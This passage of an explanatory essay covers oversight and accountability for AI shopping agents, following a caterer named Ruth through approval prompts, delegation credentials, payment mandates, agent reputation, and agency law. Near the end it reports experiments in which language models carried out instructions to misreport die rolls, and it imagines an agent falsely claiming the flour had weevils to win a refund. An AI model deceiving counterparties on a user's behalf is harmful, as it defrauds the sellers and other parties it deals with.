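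Ruth could also ask her agent to show her a plan instead of asking her to approve each action. Claude Code's users approve 97% of individual requests but reject 39% of the plans it proposes. They may reject plans mainly because they would have done the job differently, not because the plans are dangerous, but they are at least reading them. A list of tomorrow's orders, with the unusual ones at the top, would probably get more of her attention than a dozen prompts during the day.

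### What an approval proves

Companies often say an agent is under human oversight because a person approves its actions. The approval prompt shows only that the person had a chance to object. Whether they used it could matter later if a customer loses money and someone has to answer for the loss.

Claude Code's users approve 97% of requests, but that figure alone can't show whether they are careful. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which 30 are bad. A careful reviewer who rejects exactly those 30 has a 97% approval rate, but so does a careless one who rejects 30 at random and catches about one of the bad ones. Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands is much better evidence, because the researchers knew which request each person should have refused.

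Hsu and colleagues propose requiring banks to back up such claims. Hsu used to head the American agency that supervises national banks. A bank that says a person approves every important action by its agent would not meet the requirement if its logs showed people accepting requests by reflex. The person approving an action would also have to see exactly which account or record it would affect.

A company can tell whether oversight works only if it knows what people reject, whether those rejections were right, and how many bad requests they let through. Logs record the rejections and some clues to the rest, such as how long each person looked at a request. To find out the rest, someone has to check a sample of the decisions afterwards or plant some bad requests. Ruth could do this at home by asking her sister to slip a wrong order into the list now and then. If Ruth approves one, she should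 stop counting her approvals as a safeguard, and either forbid that kind of order or place it herself.

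## How can others check whom an agent represents, and who answers for its actions?

The mill that sells Ruth her flour receives an order from a program that is supposedly buying for her. The mill doesn't see her approval prompts, but it has to decide whether to fill the order. If the order turns out to be mistaken or fraudulent, the mill will also want to know who will cover the loss.

### What a shop needs to know

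The mill needs to know which system placed the order, whom it is acting for, and what that person has allowed it to do. Knowing one of these doesn't settle the others. The mill might know that an order came from a genuine dot but not whose dot it was, or know that the dot was Ruth's but not whether she lets it spend $2,000.

At present a shop may not know that it is dealing with an agent. If Ruth gives her agent her password, the mill's website will treat the agent as Ruth. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical example of how this could go wrong in medicine. A doctor's agent logs in to a patient portal with the doctor's ordinary credentials. The portal gives it the whole record, including a specialist's video, but the agent can only process text. It suggests a diagnosis without the video, and the doctor overlooks a standard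 note that it didn't use all the information. If the portal had identified the agent as a text-only program, it could have asked for a person to watch the video.

An agent can identify itself with a label in its web requests, but anyone can copy that label, so the mill needs something harder to fake.

### How authenticated delegation works

South and colleagues propose a way for the mill to check all three things without ringing Ruth. Their method extends two widely used systems, OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect. OAuth lets one service use part of another on someone's behalf, as when a calendar app reads a traveller's flight times from an airline. With OpenID Connect, an identity provider such as Google also confirms who the user is.

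Under the proposal, an order would go like this:

1. Ruth signs in with her identity provider, which issues a credential for her.
2. She registers her agent with the same provider, or the company that runs the agent does so in the background. The agent now has a credential too.
3. Ruth signs a delegation token. It refers to the other two credentials, lists what the agent may do, and gives a date when the permission ends.
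4. The agent presents the credentials to the mill, whose software checks them before it accepts the order.

| Credential | What the mill learns | Ruth's version |
|---|---|---|
| User's ID token | For whom the agent acts | Ruth, as her identity provider knows her |
| Agent's ID token | Which system this is | Her agent, its maker and what it can't do |
| Delegation token | What the agent may do | Order flour from this mill, up to $200, until 31 December |

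The credentials carry digital signatures that anybody can check, but only someone with a secret key can produce a valid one. If a fraudster changes $200 to $2,000, the check fails. Ruth can also revoke the delegation token before it expires.

*OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), a similar proposal, includes a sample credential for an email assistant. The credential identifies the model, the company that provides it and the user who delegated the work, and it is valid for 24 hours. It allows the assistant to read and draft email and view the calendar, but not to send email. The credential therefore expresses partial trust in a form that other companies' software can enforce.

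A computer can easily enforce "read this folder but not that one" or "spend no more than $200", but it can't reliably enforce "don't share anything sensitive", because what counts as sensitive depends on the situation. South and colleagues would therefore let Ruth describe her limits in ordinary language, have a language model translate them into strict rules, and ask her to review the result. She might miss a mistake in the translation, especially in a long list. But once the rules are right, the agent can't open the folders they exclude, even if a fraudulent email tricks it.

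The system has drawbacks. Ruth might have to authorise her agent separately with every supplier, as people do when they set up a new email program, and her identity provider could learn which shops her agent visits and when. South and colleagues discuss another type of credential that would reveal less to any central company, but developers have less experience with it.

The delegation token shows only that somebody in control of Ruth's account gave this agent permission to buy flour. If a thief has taken over her account, the signatures will still be valid.

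### One flour order, from instruction to payment

Payment companies are developing a more specific version of this idea for shopping. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025, uses signed records called mandates. A checkout mandate covers what the user wants to buy, and a payment mandate covers how they want to pay. Each starts "open", with limits but no particular purchase, and becomes "closed" when the agent and the shop have settled the details.

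Suppose Ruth will be icing a wedding cake all day, so she tells her agent to buy up to 50 kilos of bread flour from her usual mill by Friday, for no more than $60. The open checkout mandate holds the product, quantity and shop, and the open payment mandate holds the budget and the card to use.

The agent finds 50 kilos for $54. Ruth is busy, so once the mill has finalised the order, the agent closes the checkout and payment mandates under the limits she set earlier. The closed checkout mandate covers only that order and goes to the mill. The closed payment mandate authorises a payment of exactly $54 for the order and goes to the companies that handle the card and the payment. If Ruth had been at her screen, she could have approved the finished order herself.

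Mastercard's Verifiable Intent, developed with Google, is meant to provide evidence of what Ruth told her agent to do. It ties the user to a cryptographic key and records the limits on the agent, according to Nishant Kaushik, chief technology officer of the FIDO Alliance, an industry standards body. Each company sees only the part it needs. If Ruth later disputes the payment, her bank can compare the purchase with what she authorised instead of relying on the agent provider's word.

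An order for 250 kilos or for the bargain oven from the supplier's email would break Ruth's limits. But an order for 50 kilos at $54 would pass even if her storeroom was already full. The mandates can show that an order was within her permission, but not that she would have wanted it.

### What is in use in 2026

Little of this is routine yet. Google and Mastercard have given their designs to the FIDO Alliance, which is turning them into shared standards. In July 2026, *AP2*, a guide from Lumar, a company that checks whether websites are ready for agents, described the protocol's adoption as "early pilots". In August, about two dozen companies, including Visa and Mastercard, formed another group to standardise how agents get authorisation (Adams, 2026, *Rain, Visa, Mastercard form agentic AI standards group*).

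Cards for agents have moved faster. On 17 September, Mastercard launched a virtual card that an agent can use without checking in before each purchase. Sataua (2026) reported in *Mastercard and Visa want AI bots at checkout* that the cardholder can cap the spending, restrict the agent to certain shops, or require approval. Visa was still deploying its equivalent at the time, but in November it released a new version of a wallet for agents (PYMNTS, *Visa Uses Payment Credentials to Verify AI Agents*, 2026). Mastercard's partnership with OpenAI includes its agent payment system, according to PYMNTS's *Mastercard Forms OpenAI and Tencent Partnerships to Drive Agentic Commerce* (2026).

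A card with a $60 limit protects Ruth even if the mill has never heard of AI agents, which is probably why cards are ahead of mandates. It protects the mill much less, because an accepted payment doesn't show whether Ruth wanted bread flour or cake flour. If she returns the flour, the mill will have to deal with her.

### Can an agent have a reputation?

If the mill can't check an agent's permission, it might look at the agent's record instead. Strangers trade on eBay partly because sellers have ratings. The ratings help buyers predict how a seller will behave and give the seller a reason to behave well, since a bad rating reduces sales.

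Hu, Rong and Van Kleek (2026) argue in *Dissociative Identity* that ratings can't work for agents built on language models. A rating helps only if it belongs to something that stays much the same, remembers what happened, has something to lose, and can't easily start again under another name. People roughly meet these conditions because each has one body and one life. An agent is a collection of parts, including a model, written instructions, tools and stored memories, and its operator can replace any of them without changing the agent's name.

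The operator of a shopping agent with 10,000 good reviews could switch to a cheaper model overnight and keep the reviews. If the cheaper model then ruined the agent's reputation, the operator could relaunch the agent under a new name. A competitor could also imitate the original agent well enough to benefit from people's trust in it. Hu and colleagues describe all three as forms of laundering.

Punishment wouldn't teach the agent much either. The model inside a typical agent doesn't change as people use it, so a bad review leaves it as it was. The operator can add a note about the review to the agent's memory, but can just as easily delete the note.

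Nowak and Sigmund showed mathematically that strangers can sustain cooperation through reputation only if the chance of knowing someone's reputation exceeds the cost of helping divided by the benefit. If a favour costs the giver $1 and is worth $4 to the receiver, people must know each other's reputations more than a quarter of the time. If the agent behind a name can change, people may know the name's reputation every time and still not know how the current agent behaves.

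Hu and colleagues make a better case against punishing agents than against predicting their behavior. A rating can be informative even if the thing being rated doesn't care about it. Recent reviews of phone apps, for example, are often useful even though apps also change without notice. Ratings of agents are likely to be worse than ratings of people, and easier to fake, but Hu and colleagues go too far when they call them meaningless. They rely on theory and studies of language models rather than a test of ratings in a real market for agents.

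### Holding a person or company to account

The agent may not need a reputation of its own, because Ruth has one. She has bought flour from the mill for years and wants to keep doing so. The company behind her agent also has customers and assets to lose. If the agent places false orders, the mill can stop serving Ruth, complain to the company, or sue.

Hu and colleagues accept this reply when an agent has an identifiable operator, as most commercial agents do today, but they think it weakens as agents hire other agents. If Ruth's agent passes a job to a second agent, which passes it to a third, she may get the blame for something she could neither understand nor control. In the extreme case, an agent keeps running after its owner has died or abandoned it, leaving nobody to blame.

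This gap is real, but it doesn't describe the agent in Ruth's inbox well. The mill can refuse orders from agents that don't name a responsible person, which would avoid the problem in most of its trade. South and colleagues' credentials would help by connecting each order to someone who will still be there after the model version is replaced.

The credentials are weaker at identifying which system is acting. Hu and colleagues object that the credentials identify a named agent but not its current parts. The sample credential in *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* does list the model and version, but not the agent's instructions or memory. Hu and colleagues want any change to an agent's parts to trigger a new check and wipe its reputation, though they admit that someone has to decide how large a change must be to count. An agent's memory changes with every email it reads, so under a strict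 version of the rule, Ruth's agent would be constantly rechecked and never build up a reputation. Hu and colleagues would also have software monitor each agent and stop it when it departs from its declared behaviour.

### Obligations without deciding what an agent is

*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) suggests a way to deal with agents that have no owner. It treats personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that a society can assign separately. A society could let an agent make contracts and require it to pay damages without giving it a vote or first settling whether it is conscious.

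Their model is maritime law. A ship can do enormous damage while its owner hides behind companies in another country, so courts allow people to sue the ship itself. If nobody defends it, the court can seize and sell the ship to pay the claim. This doesn't require anyone to believe that the ship feels guilty. New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person in 2017 for different reasons, related to the river's place in the life of the local Māori people.

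Leibo and colleagues discuss compulsory registration for agents, with a fund or insurance to cover any harm. A court could take money from the fund. It could also cancel the registration, and registered businesses would then refuse to deal with the agent. They compare the fund to the *peculium* of Roman law, money that an owner let a slave use for business. The owner's liability was limited to the value of the *peculium*.

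This proposal withstands most of Hu and colleagues' objections. The money in the fund can compensate a victim even if the agent learns nothing from losing it. Copying remains a problem, since an operator could abandon an agent that has run out of money and start an identical one. Leibo and colleagues recognise this and want registrars to record where each agent came from and who is behind it.

The Roman example also shows how the idea could go wrong. If an agent with a $500 fund ruins a $2,000 wedding order, and its owner's liability stops at the fund, the customer can't recover the other $1,500. A company could give its riskiest work to agents with small funds and keep the profits. A simpler idea is to require a human sponsor for each agent. Leibo and colleagues object that owners may escape liability by arguing that they couldn't foresee what their agents did, but lawmakers could remove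 that excuse by making owners liable anyway. Legal status for agents makes more sense as a last resort, for cases in which nobody can find an owner.

### Can agents judge whom to trust?

The mill may also use an agent, which would have to decide how far to trust Ruth's. In *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, Chu and Huang (2026) tested seven language models on 324 scenarios involving an unreliable partner. In each scenario, a model made three decisions in a row, such as whether to hand over a task, pay for a check or do the work itself. The researchers set every cost and probability, so they could calculate the best choice.

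GPT-5.6 Sol made the best choice at all three stages in 96.9% of scenarios. The other six models did so in 56.5% to 81.5% of scenarios. They often bought checks that cost more than they could save. In 32 scenarios with such a check, Gemini 3.8 Flash bought it 26 times and Claude Sonnet 5 29 times. One of these checks cost 0.30 units and reduced the expected loss by only 0.046.

A mill's agent that checks too much is probably safer than one that checks too little, although the extra checks would delay Ruth's flour. The test was also easier than real trade, because the models knew the rules that governed their partners. The mill's agent would have to estimate how many of the agents that write to it are lying.

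### Actual and apparent authority

When an order goes wrong, the mill needs to know whether it can hold Ruth to it. The law of agency has long dealt with this problem for human agents. Suppose Ruth employs an assistant, Ben, and tells him to buy up to $200 of flour. He has actual authority to do that, so if he orders $150 of flour in her name, she owes the mill $150.

Now suppose Ben orders $600 of flour. He has no actual authority, but Ruth once told the mill that Ben handles all her ordering, and she has paid for larger orders before. Ben has apparent authority because the mill could reasonably believe that Ruth had authorised this order. She must pay, though she may be able to recover the money from him. As South and colleagues explain, this rule lets people trade without investigating every employee's instructions. But the belief must come from something Ruth said or did, so a stranger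 can't acquire authority over her money by announcing that he works for her.

An AI agent isn't an agent in this legal sense. A legal agent agrees to act for someone, owes that person loyalty, and can be sued for breaking its duties, none of which is true of software. The American Law Institute's Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential 2006 summary of American law, treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. On that view, Ruth answers for her agent's order much as she would for one she typed herself, and she can't recover the money from the agent as she might from Ben.

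The agent is less like an ordinary instrument, such as her keyboard, when it does something she didn't ask for, like buying an oven. South and colleagues think it uncertain how courts will adapt ideas such as intent and apparent authority to software that makes these choices.

A signed spending limit would help both the mill and Ruth. If the agent's credential allows orders up to $200, the mill can safely accept an order for $150, but it would struggle to argue that it reasonably believed Ruth had approved one for $600.

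Whether Ruth properly authorised her agent is a separate question from whether she has to pay. Mateescu, in *Legitimate Delegation and the Preservation of Human Agency in Trustworthy Agentic AI*, argues that real authorisation can't come from default settings or from accepting a long list of general terms, and that users must choose what to delegate and be able to take it back. Mateescu also asks for clear limits, a record that users can follow, a way to contest what the agent did, and enough continued involvement that people keep the ability to supervise. These are standards for designers, not a statement of the law. A customer who never read her agent's settings could still owe the mill for the flour, even if her delegation met none of these standards.

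### Contracts, refunds and chatbots

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which 49 US states have adopted, lets two automated systems form a contract even if no person looks at it. The act dates from the 1990s, when a typical automated system reordered stock after it fell below a set level, but its wording is broad enough to cover much of what Ruth's agent does.

The act also lets people undo some mistakes. If Ruth types 250 instead of 25 on the mill's automated order page, and the page gives her no chance to correct it, she may be able to cancel, provided she acts promptly and returns the flour. It is much less clear that she could cancel if her own agent made the mistake, because the rule concerns errors that a person makes while dealing with someone else's system.

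Card rules raise a similar problem. American law generally limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use of a credit card to $50. But a use is unauthorised only if the person who made it had no actual, implied or apparent authority and the cardholder got no benefit from it. Ruth gave her agent the card, so her bank could argue that its purchases were authorised even when it misunderstood her. Mastercard told Sataua that cardholders would have the same protections with agents as they have now. When asked who would be responsible for a purchase outside the cardholder's instructions, the company didn't name anyone. It pointed to its record of those instructions, which may show that the agent disobeyed Ruth but not who has to bear the loss.

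Companies have had less success in avoiding responsibility for their own software. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ruled against Air Canada after its chatbot told a grieving passenger, contrary to the airline's policy, that he could claim a reduced fare after his trip. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. The tribunal treated it as part of the airline's website and ordered the airline to compensate him. The decision came from a small-claims body and doesn't bind other courts, but its reasoning would also apply to a caterer like Ruth. If her chatbot promises a bride a discount, she shouldn't expect to avoid responsibility by blaming the chatbot.

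If Ruth has to pay the mill because of a fault in the software, she may also have a claim against the provider that sold her the agent. Whether she would win depends on her contract with the provider and the law where she lives. For an unwanted bag of flour, legal advice would probably cost more than she could recover.

### May an agent enter the shop at all?

Some shops would rather not serve other companies' agents. Amazon's public dispute with Perplexity, an AI company whose agent can shop on Amazon for its users, began in November 2025 (Campbell, 2026, *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot*). A court temporarily banned the agent from Amazon's site, but the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, lifted the ban on 4 August 2026.

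The judges thought Amazon was unlikely to succeed in claiming that Perplexity's tool had "accessed" its servers in violation of hacking laws (Law360, *9th Circ. Vacates Amazon's Block On Perplexity AI Bot*). They held that the user, not Perplexity, accesses a site through the agent, according to *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026). They also worried that a ban "would impair consumer choice" (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban*, 2026). In September, the court left its ruling in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

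The decision was about a temporary ban and hacking laws, so Rijo reads it too broadly in concluding that no statute now lets retailers bar agents. The ruling doesn't oblige the mill to accept orders from agents, and it doesn't settle what happens if a customer breaks a shop's terms by sending an agent.

Still, the decision fits the idea that an agent is its user's instrument. If her agent's visit to the mill's website counts as Ruth's own, she gains the right to shop as she likes, but she may also find it harder to argue that what happened there had nothing to do with her.

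### Rights over a digital replica

An agent that orders flour for Ruth usually has her permission to use her name, but a digital replica of her might not. Many American states recognise a right of publicity, which lets people object when someone uses their name or likeness commercially without consent. Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, expressly protects a person's voice, including against AI imitations.

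California also limits how performers can sign away the use of their digital replicas. Since 2025, a contract term that lets a replica do work the performer would otherwise have done in person is unenforceable if the contract doesn't describe the intended uses reasonably specifically and the performer had no lawyer or union to negotiate it. Another California law protects some people after death, mainly those whose name or likeness had commercial value. In 2024, the US Copyright Office recommended a federal law to protect everyone because it found gaps in the existing rules.

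Laws of this type mostly target realistic copies of a face or voice. If someone made a fake video of Ruth recommending a brand of flour, she could probably stop it. A chatbot that writes like her and predicts whether she would take a job may use neither her face nor her voice, so digital replica laws might not cover it, even though it holds more information about her than the video does. She might have to rely on privacy law to object to the use of her emails, or on fraud law if the chatbot impersonated her.

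These rights also do little for the mill. They help Ruth stop a replica she never approved, but if a replica she did approve makes a promise in her voice, what she owes still depends on the same questions of authority as it would for any other order.

### Delegation as a way to cheat

So far, Ruth has been an honest customer with an unpredictable agent, but people can also use an agent to do things they would be ashamed to do themselves. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence Can Increase Dishonest Behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a game in which participants reported die rolls and earned more for higher numbers. Some reported the rolls themselves, while others had a machine do it and gave it instructions in different ways.

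| Who reported, and on what instructions | Participants who were honest |
|---|---|
| The participant | About 95% |
| A machine, with a rule for what to report after each roll | About 75% |
| A machine, trained on honest or dishonest examples that the participant chose | About 50% |
| A machine, with a goal set somewhere between accuracy and profit | 12% to 16% |

Honesty fell as the instructions became less explicit. To cheat with a rule, a participant had to write something like "when the die shows 2, report 6", while a participant setting a goal only had to turn a dial towards profit and leave the method to the machine. The pattern was the same whether people had to delegate or could choose to.

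The stakes were small, and some participants may not have seen a setting marked "profit" as an instruction to lie. But that ambiguity also makes the result believable outside the laboratory, where people rarely give agents exact rules. They ask for the best price or a full refund without specifying which lies are off limits.

A human assistant might refuse to lie for someone else. In further experiments, Köbis and colleagues had people write instructions for either a language model or another person. People didn't always ask the models to cheat more often than they asked other people, but the models were far more likely to carry out fully dishonest instructions. Specifically forbidding cheating in that task made the models comply less, though it usually didn't stop them altogether. These models are now old, and newer ones may refuse more often.

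This is a problem for any system that settles disputes by checking a record of what the user asked for. If Ruth tells her agent to "get my money back for the flour, whatever it takes", and it falsely claims that the flour had weevils, the record will contain no request to lie. The mill should still be able to hold her responsible, because she chose the goal, stood to gain from it, and could have told the agent to be truthful.
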